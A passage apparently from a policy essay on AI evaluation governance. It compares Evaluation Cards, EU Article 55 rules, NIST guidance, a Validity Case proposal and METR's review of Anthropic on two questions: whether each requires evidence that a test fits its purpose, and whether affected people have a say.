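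The cards don't require evidence of fit. The framework behind them includes validity among the things evaluators should report, but a card with empty fields is still acceptable. Reuel and colleagues chose to allow this because people have tended not to fill in more demanding forms. The cards also don't give affected people a say. While developing them, Reuel and colleagues interviewed evaluators, engineers and people who work on policy, who are also the tool's main intended users.

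| Arrangement | Does it require evidence of fit? | Do affected people have a say? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | Article 55 mainly requires a procedure; the voluntary Code asks for external validity | Not under Article 55 |
| NIST's guidance | It recommends such evidence, but is voluntary | It recommends consulting experts in the field |
| Validity Case (a proposal) | Yes, for each claim and use | Yes, in setting standards and challenging decisions |
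| METR's review of Anthropic | The reviewers judged whether the evidence supported the company's claim | No formal role |
| Evaluation Cards | No, but a reader can see what is missing | No |

Giving affected people a say is easier in some cases than in others. An employer knows who has applied for a job, and each applicant can challenge the decision about her. When a laboratory tests whether a general-purpose model would help someone carry out an attack, the possible victims could be anyone, and no particular person has a decision to appeal. A public regulator can act for them, but to protect them it must ask whether the test predicts what attackers could do with the model, as well as whether the laboratory ran the test correctly.
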